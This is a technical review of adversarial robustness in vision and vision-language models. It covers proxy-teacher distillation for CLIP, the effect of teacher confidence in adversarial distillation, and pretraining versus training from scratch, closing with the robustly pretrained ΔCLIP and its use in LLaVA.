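Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that standard CLIP models can often classify images that were attacked against a different CLIP model. They took four CLIP encoders (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), attacked images against each one with ten PGD steps at 1/255, and tested the other three on the attacked images. ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20 points of accuracy on multiple datasets, and the two transformers withstood the transferred attacks much better than the two ResNets. Even when the attack on ViT-B/32 used a budget of 4/255 or 8/255, the other encoders kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. ALIGN, a vision-language model unrelated to CLIP, lost at most four points on seven datasets.

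They call this proxy adversarial robustness. The name is a little misleading, because an attack computed directly on any of these encoders still fools it. The term means only that an attack computed on one network in a pair rarely fools the other.

For distillation, that is enough. Fu and colleagues freeze one CLIP as the teacher, attack each training image against the student, and give the result to both networks:

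$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{proxy}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x')\,\|\,p_T(x')\big)$$

Here p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the captions of the training classes.

Suppose the captions name a lemon, an orange and a teapot, and the image shows a lemon:

| | Lemon | Orange | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, clean image | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Student, attacked image | 5% | 93% | 2% |
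| Teacher, same attacked image | 80% | 18% | 2% |

The KL divergence is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) + 0.93 ln(0.93/0.18) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.02) = −0.14 + 1.53 + 0 = 1.39. Reducing it moves the student's probability from "orange" back to "lemon", and the loss reaches zero when the student gives 80%, 18% and 2% on the attacked image. PMG-AFT's guide starts out identical to the student, so it would also give 5%, 93% and 2%, this loss would be zero, and the student would learn nothing from the image.

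### Why this does not contradict the 2019 result

Goldblum and colleagues' 0.0% came from students trained only on clean images. When Fu and colleagues did the same with two CLIPs, a ViT-B/16 teacher and a ViT-B/32 student, average robust accuracy under PGD was 11.7%, lower than the original ViT-B/32's 17.4%. In the main method, the student trains on images attacked to fool it, and the teacher only has to label those images correctly. The teacher's collapse under a direct attack doesn't matter, because nobody attacks it during training and users deploy only the student.

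But the loss would probably have failed on the networks Goldblum and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues attacked images against a ResNet-20, a small classifier trained on a fixed set of classes, and tested six other small classifiers on them. These classifiers were 84% to 93% accurate on clean images but only 6% to 15% accurate on the attacked ones. Teachers like these would mislabel most of the attacked images. ARD avoids the problem by using the teacher's output on the clean image, which is why it got 44.61% from a standard teacher.

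Nobody has explained why attacks transfer so poorly between CLIPs. Fu and colleagues conjecture that training image and text encoders together leaves more room for two models to end up different. They don't give the attack budget for the test on small classifiers. A larger budget there could explain part of the contrast, but probably not most of it, given how much accuracy the CLIPs kept at 8/255.

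### The cost in clean accuracy and the two-stage remedy

Distillation on the student's attacks lowers CLIP's accuracy on other datasets, as most adversarial fine-tuning does. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, and their main example is Food101, a dataset of food photographs, where they report that clean accuracy fell from 75% to 61%. The real loss seems to be larger. Their results list 82.9% for the original ViT-B/32 and 75.05% for their finished method, so 75% may be the wrong starting point.

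Their remedy splits the fine-tuning into two stages:

- A warm-up with a very low learning rate (0.00005) trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on the *clean* image when the student itself receives the attacked one. This is ARD's target. After every epoch, the method also updates a running average of the weights, made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the new weights, which starts from the original CLIP.
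- The second stage uses the teacher's predictions on the *attacked* image and a learning rate a thousand times higher. Before each epoch, the method replaces the student's weights with the midpoint between them and the running average from the warm-up.

The running average can't be far from the original CLIP. After five epochs, the original weights would still make up 0.9⁵ = 59% of it, and the low learning rate keeps the other 41% close to them. The second stage therefore moves the student halfway back towards something close to the original CLIP before every epoch. A change learned in one epoch counts half in the next and a quarter in the one after, so the student's weights can't drift far.

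Fu and colleagues also offer a theorem that bounds the student's error by its distance from the teacher's predictions plus the teacher's own error. The bound would follow if the loss obeyed the triangle inequality. The KL divergence doesn't, although they write that it does. Between the distributions (50%, 50%) and (5%, 95%) it is 0.83, while going through (25%, 75%) gives 0.14 + 0.23 = 0.37. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

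### Results on 15 other datasets

These are the averages over TinyImageNet and the 15 other datasets, for ViT-B/32 students with ViT-B/16 as the teacher and a budget of 1/255 (in %):

| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.88 | 17.38 | 1.74 | none |
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 | not reported | 1,112 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.18 | 29.95 | 5.58 | 1,817 |
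| Distillation on attacked images, one stage | 52.31 | 38.06 | not reported | not reported |
| Two-stage distillation | 57.75 | 35.16 | 11.43 | 1,486 |

Without TinyImageNet, the two-stage method has 57.5% clean and 36.2% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 55.8% and 30.9% for PMG-AFT. The one-stage version is the most robust under PGD. The second stage's extra constraints lower that robustness by about three points and raise clean accuracy by five. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the two-stage student is three to six points more accurate on clean images than the original ViT-B/32. The teacher, ViT-B/16, may have helped because it is the stronger model.

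The two-stage student's accuracy is 35.2% under ten-step PGD but 11.4% under AutoAttack, so PGD misses many attacks that would succeed. PGD had almost no effect on PCAM, the tumour dataset, where the student's accuracy was 58.14% on clean images, 58.15% under PGD and 0.87% under AutoAttack.

Fu and colleagues' PMG-AFT baseline is also weaker than the original. Their figures for clean fine-tuning and TeCoA match those of Wang and colleagues, who introduced PMG-AFT, to two decimals, as does the original CLIP's 1.74% under AutoAttack, so the two studies evidently share a test set-up. But Wang and colleagues measured 17.9% for PMG-AFT and 10.3% for TeCoA under AutoAttack. The two-stage student's 11.4% is 6.5 points below that PMG-AFT result and only a point above TeCoA. With Wang and colleagues' figures, the student's lead over PMG-AFT under PGD also shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.2. This removes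 the evidence that a proxy teacher gives more robustness than PMG-AFT, though the student still has two points more clean accuracy.

Two further tests add little. At 4/255 and 8/255 the method beats TeCoA under PGD, by 17.8% to 7.9% and 5.7% to 1.4%, but there are no AutoAttack results at those budgets, where accuracy would probably be close to zero. Fu and colleagues also ran an "adaptive" attack that uses the gradients of both the student and the teacher. They report 42.5% accuracy under this attack and 35.2% under the ordinary one, so the adaptive attack is weaker. An attacker has no reason to use the teacher's gradients, because the teacher isn't part of the deployed system.

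### Fine-tuning the teacher first

Fu and colleagues also tested a CLIP teacher that had already been adversarially fine-tuned. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 adversarially on TinyImageNet, then distilled it into ViT-B/32 on the same dataset. The student's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 31.3% to 51.9%. It fell on all nine other datasets in this test, and the average across them dropped from 43.2% with the standard teacher to 25.6%.

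The student's average clean accuracy on those nine datasets was only 30.6%, so it kept more than four fifths of its correct answers under attack. It was fairly robust, but it had forgotten most of what CLIP could do. The teacher had probably forgotten the same things during its own fine-tuning, and the student learned from its outputs. The experiment is good evidence against using a teacher fine-tuned on one small labelled dataset, but weak evidence about robust teachers in general. A FARE encoder, whose training is designed to preserve CLIP's embeddings, would be a fairer test.

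### Standard teachers for small classifiers

A standard teacher can also help ordinary classifiers, whose attacks do transfer, as long as it labels the clean images. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) started from a loss that penalises the squared difference between the robust network's scores on the attacked image and a clean network's scores on the clean image. FARE later used the same idea with embeddings instead of class scores.

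In their full method, the two networks train together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}\big(M_{\mathrm{rob}}(x'),\,M_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(M_{\mathrm{nat}}(x),\,y\big)$$

The first term updates both networks. Suppose the clean network gives a dog photograph a "dog" score of 8, and the robust network gives the attacked version only 3. Minimizing the squared difference raises the 3 and lowers the 8, while the classification loss keeps the clean network accurate. The clean network, which is the teacher, never receives an attacked image, but its scores move towards ones that the robust student can match.

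On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet as the robust network and a ResNet-18 as the clean one, this method gave 88.2% clean accuracy and 57.6% under 20-step PGD at about 8/255, compared with 86.8% and 52.9% for classic adversarial training and 84.9% and 56.6% for TRADES. Cui and colleagues also report a gain of 2.44 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. They think the clean network helps because its scores reflect which classes look alike, and the student learns this structure. An adversarially trained network can confuse a dog with a truck, but a clean network's scores for a dog are much closer to those for a cat than to those for a truck.

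In the ARD experiments, by contrast, students distilled from a standard teacher were less robust than networks trained with classic adversarial training. The two studies differ in the size of the student, the form of the loss, and whether the teacher adapts to the student. I suspect the last difference matters most, since a fixed standard teacher's target scores stay equally confident whether or not the student can match them under attack. However, both networks here started from random weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a pretrained model.

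Another approach adds a clean teacher to the robust one. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) tests two additions to an existing distillation method. The first adds the clean teacher's soft labels for clean images, and the second also distills the clean teacher's internal features. Clean accuracy improved without a significant drop in robust accuracy, but training took about 1.5 times as long.

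The main measure there is the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, 2ab/(a + b), which penalises a model that is good at only one of the two. A model with 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy scores 63%, and near those values a percentage point of robust accuracy counts about as much as three of clean accuracy. A gain in clean accuracy therefore raises the score only if the loss in robust accuracy is less than about a third as large. Both additions beat the baseline on this measure when each method used the better of two regularization settings.

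### Standard CLIP and natural shifts

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use "robust" in a different sense in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*. They describe CLIP as a robust teacher because it stays accurate on sketches, artistic renderings and other images that differ naturally from its usual photographs. They aim to pass this robustness on to a smaller classifier using only ImageNet images.

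Discrete adversarial distillation uses attacks to generate varied training images. It computes an attack on an ImageNet photograph that raises the teacher's classification loss, then passes the result through a VQGAN, an image model that encodes a picture as entries from a fixed codebook and reconstructs it from them. It discards every image that the teacher no longer classifies correctly. The student then trains on the original photographs, with both their labels and the teacher's outputs as targets, and on the reconstructed images, with only the teacher's outputs. The method generates these images once for each teacher, which avoids the elevenfold computation of attacking the student at every step.

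Zhou and colleagues report that a ViT-B student reached 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 65.1% on ImageNet-Rendition, improvements of 17.8% and 11.3% on the best earlier results. Even with only clean ImageNet images, a ResNet-34 that learned from CLIP's outputs was more robust to natural shifts than one trained with the best regularization methods.

The opposite happened with small perturbations, where distilling a standard teacher on clean images gave 0.0%. Accuracy on sketches depends on which features a network uses for typical images, and the teacher's outputs on clean photographs carry some of that information. An attacker looks for the worst direction among more than a hundred thousand pixel values, and those outputs contain almost no information about it. The adversarial part of the method doesn't change this, because the attacks target the teacher instead of the student and the VQGAN's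 reconstruction probably removes much of the exact pixel pattern. There is no reason to expect these students to withstand PGD.

### Why very robust teachers often fail

Robust models can be bad teachers. Goldblum and colleagues showed this with WideResNets, and later studies have found the same problem in methods that train on attacked images. Standard teachers are therefore of interest for more than saving computation.

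Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that a robust teacher became less accurate on images attacked against its student as training went on. The attacks became harder as the student became more robust, and the teacher had never trained on them. Their method reduces the teacher's influence when the teacher gives the true class a low probability on the attacked image, and also ties the student's prediction to its own prediction on the clean image, as TRADES does. A CLIP teacher could have the same problem. Fu and colleagues report its accuracy against attacks on standard encoders, which matches the start of fine-tuning, but its accuracy may be lower by the end.

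Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, compared teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard. Each taught a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same distillation method. The last column gives the drop in the student's accuracy under PGD between its best and its final epoch:

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Transferable samples | Student's drop from its peak |
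|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 19.9% | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 67.7% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 14.9% | 7.01 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 98.1% | 0.15 |

TRADES without a teacher reached 46.46%, so two of these four teachers, including the most robust one, made the student worse. Teacher size doesn't explain this, since the smallest network in the table produced the worst student and the second smallest produced the best.

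The column on transferable samples does follow the students' results. To compute it, Lee and Chung attack an image against the student, which gives a perturbation δ_S, and separately against the teacher, which gives δ_T. The image counts as transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

The student's attack must move the teacher's output closer to what an attack on the teacher produces than to the teacher's output on the clean image.

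This is compatible with the results of Fu and colleagues, whose method works because attacks on the student don't fool the teacher. The two studies measure different things. Suppose a teacher gives a clean dog photograph 95% for "dog". If an attack on the student lowers this only to 94%, the teacher's output is hardly different from the true label. If the attack lowers it to 65%, the teacher is still right, but its lower confidence indicates that the image has become harder, and the attack is probably transferable in Lee and Chung's sense. If the attack lowers it to 20%, the teacher gives the student a wrong label, which Fu and colleagues need to avoid. In both studies, a good teacher classifies the student's attacked images correctly, and Lee and Chung's results suggest that it should also not be too confident about them.

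They found that when teachers gave confident outputs on these images, the students' predictions under attack varied strongly with the choice of training data. Mixing the true labels into a good teacher's outputs, which makes them more confident, steadily increased this variation. To reduce it, they weight each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version, which is zero when the teacher is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. With the most robust teacher, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier distillation method. With the least robust teacher in the table, a larger version of the same network, the weighting made almost no difference (52.7% against 52.6%), but the student was still more accurate under AutoAttack than the one from the most robust teacher.

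A follow-up study, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), traced the effect to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, even at the point of highest robust accuracy. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet. Small networks seem unable to robustly learn some images that larger ones can.

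A large teacher may be confident about such an image because it uses a feature that the student can't represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising accidental details of the image, and an attacker can exploit those details on new images. If the teacher is uncertain, the student doesn't need to memorise them. Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network with two classes, set up so that the student can't represent one feature. The proof shows that the mechanism can work, but whether it explains real networks has to be judged from the experiments.

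Lee and Chung's experiments mostly support the idea that a teacher's confidence on unlearnable images makes its student less robust. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones, the student of a confident teacher became much less robust, while the student of an uncertain teacher stayed stable. They also compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. On the unlearnable images, the confident teacher had an average entropy of 0.06 and the uncertain one 1.88, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. The confident teacher's students averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.6%. The teachers also differ in how they were built and trained, so this comparison alone can't show that confidence caused the gap. But across a larger set of public robust models, the student's robustness correlated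 positively with the teacher's entropy on these images and negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy.

For small students on CIFAR-10, a robust teacher's confidence on the student's hardest images predicts the result better than the teacher's robustness does. Lee and Chung's MobileNetV2, trained using ARD with the 73.7% teacher, reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 44.7% under 20-step PGD. Goldblum and colleagues got 84.2% and 44.6% for the same student architecture with a standard teacher whose robust accuracy was 0.0%. The match is partly luck, because the training recipes differ and Lee and Chung's baseline without a teacher was two points less robust. Still, the student of the most robust of these teachers did little or no better than the student of a teacher with no robustness.

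A teacher's robustness still matters. In all of these CIFAR-10 distillation studies, the best students had moderately robust teachers, which beat the standard teachers of Goldblum and colleagues by about six points.

Confidence might also explain part of what happened to the CLIP teachers. The original ViT-B/32 picks the right caption out of 200 for only 56% of TinyImageNet's images, so a standard CLIP teacher is probably unsure about many of the training images. Adversarial fine-tuning on TinyImageNet would make a teacher more certain about those images, as well as making it forget other datasets. Measuring the entropy of each teacher's outputs would be a simple way to check, but Fu and colleagues didn't report it.

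## Comparison with robust training from scratch

The most robust teacher in Lee and Chung's distillation study was a WideResNet-94-16 from the RobustBench leaderboard, with 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Among the networks discussed above that started from standard weights, the best was the ViT-L of Lv and colleagues, which reached 51.1%. This gap of more than 22 points doesn't prove that fine-tuning is the worse method, because the leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench start from random weights but also train on large numbers of synthetic images. Few experiments keep the network, the data and the amount of computation the same, which is necessary to isolate the effect of the starting weights.

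### CIFAR-10

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from standard ImageNet weights and from random weights. Both runs used ten-step PGD at 8/255 for 40 epochs. The network that started from random weights underfit, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Standard pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. ViT-B reached 48.3% with the 1,000-class ImageNet weights, which implies roughly 32% from random weights. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet, with roughly 21,000 classes, helped slightly less.

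Forty epochs on 50,000 small images is very little training for a transformer with random weights. Mo and colleagues found no benefit from doubling the length to 80 epochs, but those runs started from pretrained weights, and an underfitting network is much more likely to gain from extra epochs. By the K + 1 count, the 40 epochs take 22 million image passes (one forward and one backward pass for one image), compared with 384 million for 300 epochs of standard training on ImageNet, the length that Mo and colleagues mention for Swin. Anyone who would have to run the pretraining could instead train from random weights for many times more epochs.

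Starting from standard weights also wasn't enough for every network. ConViT-B, a transformer with some built-in preference for nearby patches, reached only 34.2% accuracy under AutoAttack this way. Mo and colleagues then weakened the attacks in the early epochs by randomly blocking the attack's gradient through some attention layers and removing the perturbation from some patches. They reduced both effects linearly to zero over the first 5 to 20 epochs, and accuracy rose to 49.3%. This closely resembles epsilon scheduling.

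Convolutional networks need pretraining much less. The TRADES network that Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 in 2019 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mo and colleagues' best ViT-B, pretrained on more than a million ImageNet images and fine-tuned with the weakened early attacks, had 84.9% and 53.8%, though the two models were trained with different losses.

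Jeddi and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, using the same convolutional network, a WideResNet-28-10, for both. Classic adversarial training from scratch reached 62% clean accuracy and 20.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and took about 5,000 minutes. Adversarial fine-tuning reached 68.2% and 23.3% in 486 minutes, or about 1,240 minutes including the standard training that came first. The gap would probably have been smaller if training from scratch had been stopped before it overfitted. On CIFAR-10, adding half a million images to the standard training phase raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 51.7% to 52.8%.

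The results under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are easier to compare side by side:

| Network | Starting weights | Adversarial training data | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Random | CIFAR-10 | about 32 |
| ViT-B, weakened early attacks | Standard, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 50.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, modified | Robust, ImageNet | ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 58.2 |
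| WideResNet-94-16 | Random | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 73.7 |

The two most accurate networks trained on far more attacked images than the others. That is a more likely explanation for their accuracy than size, which can't explain the whole pattern because, among the other RobustBench teachers, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.4% and the larger WideResNet-34-10 only 56.9%. None of the fine-tuned networks in the table used generated images, although they could have, so their scores are probably well below what fine-tuning a standard pretrained model could reach.

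### ImageNet with the same data on both sides

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, isolated the starting point better. They trained each network for 50 epochs on ImageNet with two-step APGD at 4/255, once from random weights and once from standard weights that had learned from the same 1.28 million images. The pretrained networks therefore had no additional data. Three of the networks have a convolutional stem, which replaces the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few small convolutions. The isotropic ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that, like a ViT, keeps the same resolution throughout. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, in %:

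| Network | Random start | Standard start | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 4.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 | 8.3 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 7.3 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 9.9 |

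Starting from standard weights gave higher clean and robust accuracy in all six comparisons. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the low initial clean loss, which helps early in adversarial training. That matches the loss curves of Ngnawé and colleagues, although many of their networks failed from standard weights at the same attack strength. Their datasets were much smaller than ImageNet. Fifty epochs of ImageNet give about 46,000 weight updates at a batch size of about 1,400, so a network that learns slowly at first has time to recover.

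The adversarial phase takes 50 epochs × 3 passes = 150 passes per image in both cases. If standard pretraining took 300 epochs at one pass per image, the total for the model that starts from it is 450 passes per image, enough for 150 epochs of adversarial training from random weights.

A better recipe can help a random start as much as pretraining does. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) shows that the strong data augmentation common in ordinary training works for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but gives poor results for a vision transformer. According to Singh and colleagues, the paper's recipe uses mild augmentation, an ε that rises during a warm-up, and large weight decay. With this recipe, a ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% under AutoAttack after 110 epochs of one-step adversarial training, or 220 passes per image. This is 7.3 points above the random start in the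 table, so for this network the recipe and the extra passes together helped more than pretraining, which added 4.5 points.

Pretraining can also make heavy augmentation, which mixes and distorts images, useful for adversarial training. When Singh and colleagues used it to train a ConvNeXt from random weights, training failed. Starting from standard weights, it raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, again with 150 passes per image. It barely changed the robust accuracy of the ViT and the isotropic networks, which needed longer training to benefit.

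Training from random weights can catch up with fine-tuning if it runs long enough. Singh and colleagues compare their ViT-B, fine-tuned from standard pretrained weights, with one that other researchers trained from random weights for 300 epochs with two attack steps. The model trained from random weights reached 53.5% under AutoAttack after 900 passes per image, and the fine-tuned model reached 50.0% after 150. Counting another 300 passes for pretraining, fine-tuning took half the computation of the longer run and scored 3.5 points lower. No one has published a run from random weights at 450 passes, which would show which start is better for the same computation.

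Very short fine-tuning falls well behind longer adversarial training on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs with five attack steps at 4/255. Their Swin-B reached 38.6% robust accuracy, slightly above the 38.1% of the best RobustBench entry at the time. Their ViT-B reached 34.6%, more than 15 points below the ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs. The two recipes differ in more than length, but Singh and colleagues also observe that earlier work on short fine-tuning, including that of Jeddi and colleagues, did not match full adversarial training.

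The evidence is mixed on whether pretraining on more data helps. Singh and colleagues found no additional benefit from weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which agrees with Mo and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10. However, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found a large benefit from such weights on six small datasets. Those datasets include classes such as aircraft variants and flowers, so the extra pretraining classes may matter more there than on ImageNet. Jeddi and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet also gained 7.5 points under PGD at 2/255 from billion-scale standard pretraining.

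At 8/255, Singh and colleagues' best network, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, reached 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. They started from standard weights and trained it at 4/255 for 50 epochs, then at 8/255 for 25 more, a total of 225 passes per image. A larger transformer that other researchers trained from scratch at 8/255 for 110 epochs reached 28.7%. Both results add to the doubts about the 47.4% that Yuan and colleagues report for a fully fine-tuned ViT-B at 8/255.

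### The cost for CLIP in image passes

The difference in cost is far larger for CLIP, because its pretraining set was so large. The table sets the two-epoch recipe of Schlarmann and colleagues against CLIP's original training, with and without attacks. The last column assumes a machine that processes 1,000 image passes per second:

| Training | Images seen | Passes per image seen | Total passes | Time |
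|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 400 million × 32 | 1 | 12.8 billion | 148 days |
| The same training with ten attack steps | 400 million × 32 | 11 | 140.8 billion | 4.5 years |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, FARE or TeCoA | 1.28 million × 2 | 11 | 28.2 million | 8 hours |

By this count, adversarial pretraining takes about 5,000 times as much computation as adversarial fine-tuning. If the organisation that fine-tunes CLIP also has to do the standard pretraining, the ratio falls to 11. Adversarial pretraining also happens only once, though, and everyone who downloads the resulting model gets the robustness without repeating the computation.

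Robust training from scratch can also take fewer than 141 billion passes, because it doesn't have to use ten attack steps on full-size images throughout. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a robust CLIP from scratch in three stages. The images grew from 112 to 224 to 336 pixels on each side, and the number of PGD steps from two to three to four. Their encoder cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 64, 256 and 576 patches in the three stages. If computation is proportional to the number of patches, one adversarial update takes 3 × 64/256 = 0.75 of an ordinary full-size pass in the first stage, 4 passes in the second and 11.25 in the third. Training that mostly uses small images can therefore take less computation than ordinary CLIP training, as long as the later stages are short.

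### A robustly pretrained CLIP against FARE and TeCoA

Wang and colleagues trained only the image encoder of ΔCLIP on attacked images from the beginning. The text encoder went through standard pretraining first and stayed frozen during the adversarial training. The attack perturbs a batch of images so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them to the right ones. The data came from DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion image-caption pairs, with half the captions replaced by model-written ones.

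The table gives zero-shot accuracy (%) on clean images and under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE models were trained at 4/255. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set, ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

| Test set | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | TeCoA ViT-L/14 | FARE ViT-L/14 | ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels |
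|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 / 0 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 / 0 | 64.1 / 30.6 | 62.2 / 23.3 | 66.7 / 49.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 / 0 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 46.1 / 21.6 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 89.1 / 0 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 91.3 / 81.5 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 / 0 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 / 0 | 54.2 / 34.3 | 56.7 / 30.9 | 68.3 / 57.4 |
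| Average | 74.5 / 0 | 54.5 / 27.6 | 56.3 / 23.8 | 68.4 / 52.1 |

ΔCLIP's average robust accuracy is nearly twice TeCoA's, and its lead is largest on datasets other than ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, where ImageNet fine-tuning did badly, Wang and colleagues report a gain of about 70 points over TeCoA and FARE. The attack seems reasonably strong, since the ImageNet scores for TeCoA and FARE are within about two points of those that Schlarmann and colleagues measured.

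ΔCLIP's robustness is reported to come at "little-to-no cost" in clean performance. Clean accuracy falls only slightly on ImageNet, but it falls 31 points on ImageNet-A and eight on ObjectNet. ΔCLIP is also larger than the CLIP ViT-L/14 in the table and was trained on more data with better captions, so the right baseline would be a ViT-H/14 trained the same way without attacks. That model would probably have higher clean accuracy than the ViT-L/14. ΔCLIP does beat the original CLIP on sketches and renditions, and at retrieving COCO images from captions (49.2% against 37.1%).

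### Which difference explains the gap

ΔCLIP and the fine-tuned encoders differ in almost every respect, and Wang and colleagues didn't vary one factor at a time. Singh and colleagues also used a budget of 4/255 in their ImageNet experiments, so their results allow rough estimates of the effects of individual factors.

A ViT-H/14 has about twice as many weights as a ViT-L/14. In the ImageNet experiments, a similar increase, from 38.8 million weights (ViT-M) to 86.6 million (ViT-B), raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.2% to 50.0% with 50 epochs and the same recipe. ConvNeXt gained two points from a somewhat smaller increase in size. Size alone would therefore explain a few of the 17.5 points by which ΔCLIP leads TeCoA on ImageNet.

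Higher resolution helps slightly. Singh and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B trained on 224-pixel images. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 56.1% at 224 pixels, 57.3% at 256 and 56.6% at 320, even though more pixels give the attacker more to change. Training at 336 pixels, as ΔCLIP did, may help more than only testing at higher resolution, but the effect is unlikely to be more than a few points.

The fine-tuned encoders, however, had the advantage of more attack steps during training, with ten compared to two to four for ΔCLIP. In the ImageNet experiments, going from one step to two added 1.1 points and going from two to three added 0.7, so this difference is minor too.

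The remaining differences are the amount of adversarial data and the starting point. FARE and TeCoA were trained on 2.6 million attacked images, counting each epoch separately. A single pass through a billion images uses about 400 times as many, and these images come with varied captions and show far more kinds of things than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Xing and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose steadily as they fine-tuned CLIP on more captioned web images, up to a million. By contrast, starting from a standardly trained model improved the result in all six ImageNet comparisons, where the data were the same.

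FARE and TeCoA probably do worse than adversarial pretraining because they see so few attacked images, and continuing CLIP's training on a billion of them would probably close most of the gap. No one has run this experiment at that scale. It would take nearly as much computation as adversarial pretraining, so starting from standard CLIP would save only the early epochs. In practice, choosing between fine-tuning on a small dataset and robust pretraining at web scale means choosing how much computation to use.

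### Captioning and question answering

ΔCLIP can also replace the encoder in LLaVA. Wang and colleagues then added a second defence, adversarial instruction tuning, which perturbs images to make LLaVA predict the wrong next word of its answer and trains it to predict the right one. They report that the resulting model, Δ²LLaVA, improves robustness over the best earlier systems by about 30% in captioning and about 20% in question answering.

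It isn't clear whether these are points or relative gains. FARE's COCO score in LLaVA at 4/255 was 40.9, so a relative gain of 30% would add about 12 points rather than 30. The same summary gives the 17.5-point difference in the table for ImageNet classification as "~20%", so points are more likely, which would make the gain large. But Wang and colleagues had to train LLaVA anew with ΔCLIP, which FARE doesn't require.

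The adversarial instruction tuning increased robustness when it started from a ΔCLIP encoder, but produced a "completely crashed model" when it started from a standard CLIP encoder. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial pretraining matters. It's weak evidence for a general rule, since raising the attack strength gradually might have prevented the crash, as it often did in Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments. If the image encoder stayed frozen, as it does in ordinary LLaVA training, a simpler explanation would be a limit like the one Nern and colleagues proved for linear heads.

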